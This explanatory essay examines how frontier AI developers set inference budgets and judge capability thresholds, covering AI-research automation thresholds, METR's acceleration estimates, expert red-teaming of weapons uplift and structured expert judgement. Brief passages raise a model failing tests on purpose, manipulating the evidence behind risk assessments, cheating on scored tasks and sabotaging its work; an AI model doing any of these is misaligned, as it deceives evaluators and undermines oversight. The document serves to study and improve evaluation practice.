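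Google says it checks for material changes in capability when it completes a post-training run, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A new mode that only uses more inference compute doesn't require such a run, so a large increase in inference budget might never trigger the check unless Google counts the mode as a new version. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the update an overall improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

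METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The framework calls for tests that use a model's highest-capability settings and the best available harnesses to approximate what an adversary could get out of it. This would rule out testing a model at low reasoning effort and selling it at high effort. But the highest setting on a single request doesn't cap total spending, because a user can still run an agent for days or start a thousand of them.

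The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and to give evaluators enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. How much is enough depends on the threat the developer has in mind. Each company must also write a framework that includes a "high-level description" of how it assesses risks. METR (2025) takes this to include how the company will meet the code's commitments on risk assessment, but a company could provide such a description without stating a compute budget.

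The cards and reports that developers publish with their models are the natural place for these numbers. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google refers to "high levels of inference" without saying how high. For more detail on its evaluations, Google points readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the previous model.

Google's reporting has since become much longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on elicitation and another on outside testing. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomes the report's 217 pages but complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant. Reporting the token limit, number of attempts and average cost would take one line per test, and would let readers judge whether a low score was due to the model or the budget.

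### Whose budget a test should match

The right budget limit for a safety test depends on the threat, since a government could realistically spend $10 million but a teenager with a subscription could not. For misuse by people with little money or expertise, testers should start with the strongest product those people can buy. An AI Ultra subscriber doesn't pay separately for each answer, so the relevant budget is whatever Google is willing to spend on that subscriber. If Google raises that amount, it has a good reason to test again.

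Google's decision to account for inference costs in its hacking tests makes sense for assessing criminals who attack many targets, because the cost per success matters most to them. Relying on the same adjustment would be a mistake when an attacker needs only one success against an important target, where Google's separate finding about high levels of inference matters more.

A state or a large company could afford the $10 million, but it could also hire people. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a human engineer, the same money pays for about 83,000 hours, or 42 years of full-time work. If a model needs $10 million to do what a small team could do in a year, it adds little to what that state could already do. The comparison is less reassuring where experts are scarce or unwilling to help, or where the attacker needs results faster than people can produce them.

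Falling prices complicate all of these limits. The cost of matching o3's 75% score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of 55 to 400 within a year. A similar fall would reduce the cost of a $10 million capability to between $25,000 and $182,000. Much of the drop on ARC-AGI-1 came from newer models, which should get their own safety tests. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model when hardware becomes cheaper, so its tests need a wider margin than those for a model that the developer can restrict later.

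The best test of how well AI models do AI research may be their developer's own use of them. Google warns in version 3.1 that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk", but it doesn't expect this in machine-learning research, where it already spends as much as anyone. It therefore uses evidence of how far models have accelerated its own work, alongside formal evaluations. That evidence reflects whatever Google actually spends on AI agents, which may be far more than any evaluation team could get for a benchmark.

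## AI research thresholds defined by cost

Some capability thresholds set an inference budget by defining a capability as doing certain work at a certain cost, often the cost of employing the people who do it now. Thresholds for automating AI research set the largest of these budgets. Developers watch for this capability because AI systems that could replace the people who build them might speed up AI progress faster than anyone can prepare for the risks. Testing for the capability exactly as defined could cost as much as a company's whole research staff.

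### What each definition lets an AI spend

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a list of "tripwires", abilities that should trigger strong safeguards. An AI meets the tripwire for AI research if it can do all the tasks of a top AI company's main capability research teams "for similar total costs", where a human researcher's costs include salary, benefits and computing power. An AI also meets it by dramatically speeding up progress compared with 2022–2024, by whatever mechanism. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

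Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a similar pair of conditions, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at costs "within a factor of 5". The second is that AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research.

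METR's comparison of safety policies quotes two more definitions. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Microsoft's critical level requires a model to automate all of AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs".

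*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, ties the budget to computing power instead of wages. The accompanying forecast defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that a company could run on 5% of its compute, with 30 copies for every research engineer it employs. Each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers the coding involved in AI research but not the choice of what to research.

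The table applies these definitions to a hypothetical company that has 100 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and spends $10 billion a year on compute.

| Definition | Work the AI must do | Yearly budget in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwire | All tasks of the main research teams | About $100 million |
| Anthropic's replacement condition | All work of research scientists and engineers | Up to $500 million |
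| Google DeepMind's automation level | All work of a research team | About $10 million for a team of ten |
| Microsoft's critical level | All AI research and development | A fraction of $100 million |
| *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder | Coding only, but far more of it | $500 million |

Anthropic and *AI 2027* allow the same total spending here but require very different amounts of work. If all 100 researchers were engineers, the superhuman coder would run as 3,000 copies and do the coding of at least 90,000 engineers. That works out to about $5,600 a year for each engineer's worth of work, compared with $5 million under Anthropic's condition. A model could meet Anthropic's condition long before it was cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder.

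Anthropic's threshold also leaves unclear whether the cost of human researchers includes the computing power they use for experiments. If each researcher in the example used another $4 million of computing power a year, the limit would rise from $500 million to $2.5 billion. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean the team that is easiest to replace or every team in turn, which would be much harder to meet.

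### Anthropic's changes to the threshold in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) had no cost condition. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added the replacement condition and its factor of 5. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of updates that it meant the February wording to require a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities, but that readers could also have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve.

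Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate the gain in one year would be 81-fold, not 18-fold.

The July version raised the threshold again. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI contributed much to research, and still do, but would now gain only 5 without AI's help. April's version compared the actual rate with the rate expected without AI, and by that comparison AI has doubled progress. The July version also compares the actual rate with the fastest one seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, so the company would now need 20 points a year. Anthropic argues that if AI only offsets a slowdown,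 the trend may well continue rather than speed up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why nobody runs the full test

A literal test of Karnofsky's definition would give an AI team the work of 100 researchers for a year. At $1 million per researcher, one trial would cost $100 million and five would cost $500 million. AISI paid $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6. At that price, $100 million buys about 118 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many as Epoch allowed for most attempts in the original MirrorCode study.

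| Design | One trial | Five trials |
|---|---|---|
| AI team at the human cost | $100 million | $500 million |
| AI team at the human cost, with a human team for comparison | $200 million | $1 billion |
| AI team at five times the human cost | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

Even five trials would give only a very rough estimate of reliability. If all five succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 48% to 100%.

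The model would also be out of date before the first trial ended. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. A trial that started that day would run until mid-2027, but by 9 November Anthropic had released at least four newer models. The result would come too late to affect a decision about the model's release or its immediate successors.

The human comparison team in the table would be hard to assemble at any price. It would need the same starting code and computing power as the AI team, and it would have to work without AI, because the question is whether AI can replace people. A company's ordinary staff can't serve as the team because they use AI all day. Few companies would take 100 researchers off their normal work for a year and forbid them to use their usual AI tools. Without such a team, testers would have to guess how much people would have achieved, and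 they could mistake the effects of a good or bad year across the field for a difference between people and AI.

Someone also has to grade the work. A program can check a MirrorCode solution against the original, but a year of research produces ideas, failed experiments and judgements about what to try next. Karnofsky notes that many research tasks may be hard to evaluate without months of waiting and a large compute budget. An idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so grading it properly may require another expensive training run.

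A successful trial would itself be dangerous, because the AI team would have produced a year's worth of real advances in AI, perhaps including a more capable model, before the company had the safeguards that the threshold is supposed to trigger. The company could lock the results away, but the agents would already have worked with its code and a great deal of its computing power. Denying them access to both would make the trial safer but less like the job it is meant to test. According to Anthropic's policy, AI systems may by this stage do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so testers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence.

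An obvious reply is that AI agents don't need a year. A company could run many more than 100 at once and finish the same amount of work in weeks. This would help with the problem of outdated models, but only up to a point, because some research has to happen in sequence. If a share s of the year's work can't be sped up and the rest goes k times as fast, the trial takes

s + (1 − s) / k

years. Suppose 20% of the year goes on training runs that each depend on the result of the last. With the rest of the work ten times as fast, the trial takes 3.4 months, and no number of agents can bring it below 2.4 months. The bill stays at $100 million if the same work uses the same number of tokens. A failure would also be harder to interpret, since a thousand agents may fail because they coordinate badly and not because they lack research skill. And a shorter trial makes success more dangerous, as it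 leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

A threshold with a smaller compute budget can still be hard to test directly if the capability is harmful. Magic, a company that makes coding models, included in its hacking threshold the case where a talented undergraduate has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure in three months with $1 million in compute. Five trials would cost only about $5 million in compute, but nobody could responsibly run them on a real power grid.

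### Limit evals and cheaper prerequisites

For thresholds that can't be tested, Karnofsky proposes the limit eval, the hardest test of a dangerous capability that someone could in principle run and use within about a year. His example for weapons is a test in which a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. For AI research, he suggests using tasks from researchers' real work and separately tracking whether AI progress is speeding up. The tracking matters because AI could accelerate research through skills that complement people's instead of matching them.

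A limit eval is useful even if nobody runs it, because testers can design cheaper tests around it. If every model that could pass the limit eval would also pass some easier test, a model that fails the easier test lacks the capability the limit eval measures. For example, a model that can't fix a broken training script can't run a research department. Passing the easier test proves much less, because fixing scripts is only a small part of the job.

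Failing the easier test is stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model could automate AI research. A model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. A failure would lower the testers' estimate from 10% to 1.4%, while a pass would raise it only to 15%.

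A small inference budget makes even a failure, the informative result, less informative. Suppose a tight token cap lowers the pass rates to 50% for a model with the ability and 30% for one without it. A failure then lowers the chance that the model has the ability only from 10% to 7%, because a capable model would often run out of tokens. A developer who relies on failures therefore has to give the easier tests generous budgets, which is affordable. The reasoning also doesn't hold if the model fails on purpose, or if it could do the research without the tested skill.

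Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists several such tests, including writing efficient low-level code, forecasting time series, training a language model, training a simulated four-legged robot and building a new compiler. Anthropic can also rule out the threshold for a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument depends on the judgement that Mythos 5 was itself below the threshold.

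Once models pass all the easier tests, developers no longer have failures to reassure them. Karnofsky argues that if a model does well even on the limit evals, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly. In February 2026, Anthropic was close to this position on an easier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short, but said that ruling the ability out was increasingly difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Regardless of that judgment, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly better than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the entry-level threshold with the much higher one about two years of progress.

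### Asking the staff

Opus 4.5's system card, from November 2025, also describes an internal survey of 18 Anthropic staff, most of them among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code. None thought the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. The median respondent estimated that it had doubled their productivity.

None of the 18 respondents said yes, but the share of similar staff who would have said yes could still be as high as 19%. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't make the respondents better judges. They all work with the same models and talk to the same colleagues, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

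People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Anthropic's employees have mixed incentives too, because reporting large gains makes the company look good to investors, but crossing a threshold may bring safeguards that slow their work.

More recent answers are much higher. METR conducted informal Slack polls and interviews with Anthropic staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

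If research moved 12 times as fast, Anthropic would have far exceeded its acceleration threshold. METR estimated from benchmark scores that the actual acceleration was about twofold. Exaggeration may explain part of the difference, but the two numbers also measure different things. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may wait just as long for experiments to finish, and some of the extra output may go into work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

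### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is far from full replacement. If work led by Claude took no time and the remaining 74% went no faster, research overall would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads mostly routine tasks that were never slowing the research down.

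Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the rating model wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people led, Claude's true share in August would be about 18%. But the same error in February would have produced a figure of at least 10%, so a constant bias can't explain the rise. A bias that grew over the six months could explain it, for example if newer rating models wrongly credited Claude more often or if it became harder to tell who was leading.

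Neither the survey nor the index tests the cost condition. A model could lead all of the research but cost 50 times as much as the staff, which would not meet the condition's factor of 5. Checking the condition would require Anthropic to publish what Claude's share of the work costs and what people would have charged for the same work.

### Two papers and one time horizon

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing research itself in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

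The study shows why cheap prerequisite tests may be misleading once models pass them. The agents could do the engineering that most automated tests measure, but this wasn't enough to produce research that experts in the subject would accept.

Two papers are too few, though, to show how often agents would fail. Zero acceptances out of two is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 84%. The study also didn't compare the agents with people who had started from the same questions. If the authors would have rejected half of such human attempts, two rejections in a row would happen a quarter of the time. The authors knew their subjects better than an outside reviewer could, but they may have preferred their own approach to a rival answer.

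METR relied on a broader judgement in June when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its time-horizon estimates for the model could hardly settle the question, because they ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored cheating. Even 270 hours is less than two months of full-time work for one person, while the threshold concerns the work of a whole staff over a year or more.

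### Measuring a twofold acceleration

Anthropic can assess its acceleration condition without a trial by looking at its own rate of progress. Through the summer, its system cards reported that no model had crossed the threshold. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Both September cards reported that external testing supported the assessment.

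METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its results on 5 November. It estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

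The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't show whether the rate has doubled. How much of the acceleration AI caused matters just as much, because Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect without AI. If AI caused just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.45, and AI multiplied it by only about 1.3. If AI caused all of the increase, it multiplied the rate by 1.9. METR's finding that most of the acceleration came from AI is consistent with any multiplier between these two values.

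The company is again compared only with itself at an earlier date, so there is no comparison group. An index built from benchmark scores also depends on the inference budgets used to produce those scores. AISI found that a larger token cap made the trend in hacking horizons about 60% steeper, so a change in test budgets over the year could be mistaken for faster research.

The estimate depended on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

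METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, the subject of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The external tests in September had raised no such doubt. Those tests assessed individual models before release, whereas METR's autumn investigation could use private data about the company's overall progress.

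Outsiders can check little of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

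METR is somewhat independent of the companies it assesses. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access and tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic had more at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

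### A threshold met by expectation

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. The card is about one model, while the prospectus refers to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

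The policy allows this because its acceleration condition applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. The condition doesn't require a model to replace the research staff, whether at five times their cost or any other. Including expectations makes the threshold a more useful warning, since a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would find out a year late. It also makes the decision depend on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check.

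Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, the policy commits it to delay development where necessary until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The policy makes a similar commitment if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. Anthropic also has to judge whether either situation exists, with much less access to its competitors' research than METR had to its own.

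## Expert judgement on weapons thresholds

Nobody can fully test whether an AI model helps people make chemical or biological weapons, because someone would have to make and use one. International treaties ban these weapons, so a full test would be unacceptable at any inference budget. Companies instead have experts work with a model on parts of the task or on harmless substitutes, then judge what the results mean for real weapons.

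### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's policy sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarce expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

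The CB-2 definition is recent. In its February version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could significantly help groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, notes that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but Anthropic's August risk report lists it as an "updated threshold". The new threshold is harder to reach in one respect, because replacing a team's experts is harder than helping the team, and easier in another, because the damage no longer has to exceed that of COVID-19.

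Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June 2026. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description is close to the February definition, but whether Mythos 5 would have met it depends on how much damage the resulting weapon could do.

### What the experts saw in Mythos 5

Anthropic used expert panels, small trials and automated tests. The panel members were red-teamers, who try to get harmful results out of a model. They explored the whole process of developing a weapon and scored the model's help on standard scales. One panel came from the consultancy Deloitte. In most of the human exercises, participants used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests.

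| Exercise | Participants or attempts | Limit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological scenario trial | Five teams of three | None stated | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Chemical trial | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | None stated | Moderate help from the model |
| Crop-disease exercise | Six biologists, each with an expert in using AI models | 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
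| Designing RNA sequences | Eight attempts, compared with 57 people | 2 hours and 1 million tokens | Above the 75th percentile of the people |
| Predicting the properties of a harmless virus | Eight attempts in each of five conditions | 24 hours and 2 million tokens | Best median score of any model tested |

The experts called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it gave them work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. But it rarely produced ideas they considered new, and it favoured elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them.

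The crop-disease exercise gave the strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities. Teams designed a defence against an invented crop disease, and graders estimated that the results would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. However, no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been on this task. There were also only six teams, and if all had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five.

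The evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 is also limited. All five plans in the biological trial had critical gaps, but zero successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it doesn't know whether any would work.

The token limits in the automated tests were far below what a well-resourced team could afford. At the price AISI paid to run Claude Opus 4.6, 2 million tokens would cost $1.70. In a second version of the RNA task, models got 24 hours, 2 million tokens and scored reports from eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, but Anthropic changed all three conditions at once, so the effect of the larger budget alone is unknown.

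Mythos 5 did well on the automated tests, so the case for placing it below CB-2 rests mainly on weaknesses that the human panels reported. This makes the panels' limits more important. Anthropic does not state a time limit for the red-teaming or the two trials. It expects that better harnesses and prompts could fix some of the failures, such as inventing citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions. Some of the reported weaknesses were therefore probably due to incomplete elicitation.

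Anthropic also discounted the strong results because getting the best out of the model takes scientific expertise, skill with AI models and often several rounds of work. That is a good reason to doubt that amateurs could match the panels, but it is less convincing for CB-2, because a well-resourced team could hire people with those skills.

Red-teamers rated the model's help with chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, while the chemists in the trial mostly reported moderate help. Anthropic has no formula for combining such ratings. Its specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic published its main reasons on both sides and called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It did not publish a probability or say how many experts would have decided differently.

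Later decisions built on this one. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5, because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The second reason is stronger, because Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as near the border of CB-2, and a modest improvement on a model that close could be enough to cross it.

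### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

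As with Magic's hacking threshold, nobody could responsibly run the full test on real systems. Someone also has to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before concluding that the model met the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI released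 the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026) that described stronger protections against harmful hacking.

Anthropic and OpenAI put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so the same evidence can lead to opposite decisions. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as below CB-2 because the evidence did not show that it had crossed that threshold, while OpenAI took precautions with Astra because the evidence did not rule out a crossing.

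A simple calculation shows when each approach makes sense. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of applying safeguards it doesn't need, and M the cost of failing to apply safeguards it does need. Treating the model as having crossed is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + M).

If a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 50% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 5%. A panel that put the probability at 30% would support "not crossed" under the 50% cut-off and "cannot rule out" under the 5% cut-off. The lower cut-off is much easier to defend for weapons that could kill millions of people.

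Neither company always follows one approach. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It still treats its strongest new models as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence against it. In *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, which covers a model for biological research, OpenAI made a firm finding that the model was at the High level for biological and chemical risks but below Critical.

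Hacking is also easier to test than biology. OpenAI needed only 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding, because it could run more evaluations on computers and see whether an attack worked. A month of additional computer tests might not show whether a novel biological design would work. OpenAI's finding still required judgement, because Irregular's tests of Astra had produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

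Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos 5 than its finding suggests. It gave Fable 5, the public version of the model, filters that block advanced biological research, and offered vetted users a way around them. Under the February policy, Anthropic would respond to a model past the threshold largely by extending existing protections to more uses, so a finding that Mythos 5 had crossed it might have changed little for the public. Theft is a bigger worry, because Anthropic kept its existing security controls even though it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards.

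Models with the same finding can also get different safeguards. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 as well, but released it with lighter biological filters than Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Fable 5 needs the stricter filters if Opus 5 doesn't, when Opus 5 looked slightly better on virology. Anthropic answered that Opus 5 had other weaknesses, including a tendency to over-engineer. Two months later, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the stricter filters.

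### A trial with 153 novices

Trials that compare people with and without a model offer more direct evidence, but few companies run them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The trial tested only written plans, so it couldn't show whether anyone had the practical skill to carry one out.

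*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested practical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

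These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore consistent with AI help nearly tripling the completion rate or cutting it by four fifths. The researchers would have needed about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

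The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect and a doubling of the likelihood of success.

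The participants used models from mid-2025, so applying the results to Mythos 5 means guessing how much a year of progress would change them.

The trial is also more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2. A comparable trial for CB-2 would need many expert teams, some of them without AI, each working on a harmless project as hard as developing a novel weapon. There may not be enough world-leading specialists to fill the comparison groups.

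### Structured expert judgement

Other fields that face rare or untestable dangers, such as nuclear safety and volcanology, use formal methods to combine experts' opinions. These methods are known as structured expert judgement. A typical process has four steps:

1. Each expert privately estimates the answer to a precisely worded question.
2. The experts discuss their reasons and the evidence.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
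4. The organisers combine the second estimates, sometimes giving more weight to experts who have proved more accurate.

The private estimates keep a senior or confident member from setting the answer for everyone. The discussion lets experts correct misunderstandings and share facts that only one of them knew.

The best-known way to set the weights comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Organisers ask the experts questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, if an expert is well calibrated, about one true answer should fall below the range, nine in the range but below the middle estimate, nine in the range but above the middle estimate, and one above the range. The calibration score is the probability that a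 perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the actual expert did. Cooke's method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving uselessly wide ones.

Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a model could replace a specialist on a certain project. The scores and weights in the table follow from the experts' answers to 20 test questions, and the other numbers are invented. The example assumes that the experts' ranges are equally narrow.

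| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate | Answers outside the range | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 3 of 20 | 0.83 | 75% |
| B | 45% | 20% | 5 of 20 | 0.27 | 24% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | Under 1% |

During the discussion, Expert A raises her estimate after learning that the testers stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens. Expert B lowers his after learning that the team whose results impressed him included a specialist. Expert C doesn't change his mind.

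The simple average of the second estimates is 17%, while the weighted average is 27%. If the company had agreed in advance to count anything over 20% as crossing the threshold, the outcome would depend on which average it used. Expert C was very sure of himself, but his ranges had missed the true answer eight times, when a well-calibrated expert would have missed about twice.

The example also shows a weakness of the method, since Expert A now largely determines the result. Colson and Cooke (2017) re-examined 33 studies and found that weighting by accuracy beat equal weights in all but one when they set the weights and judged the results on the same questions. The advantage was smaller when they judged the results on questions they had not used to set the weights.

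Finding good questions to test experts' judgement is harder for weapons than for most subjects. Organisers could ask experts to predict the results of harmless laboratory trials or unpublished AI tests. But an expert who predicts test scores well may not be as good at predicting what a hostile team could do with a model.

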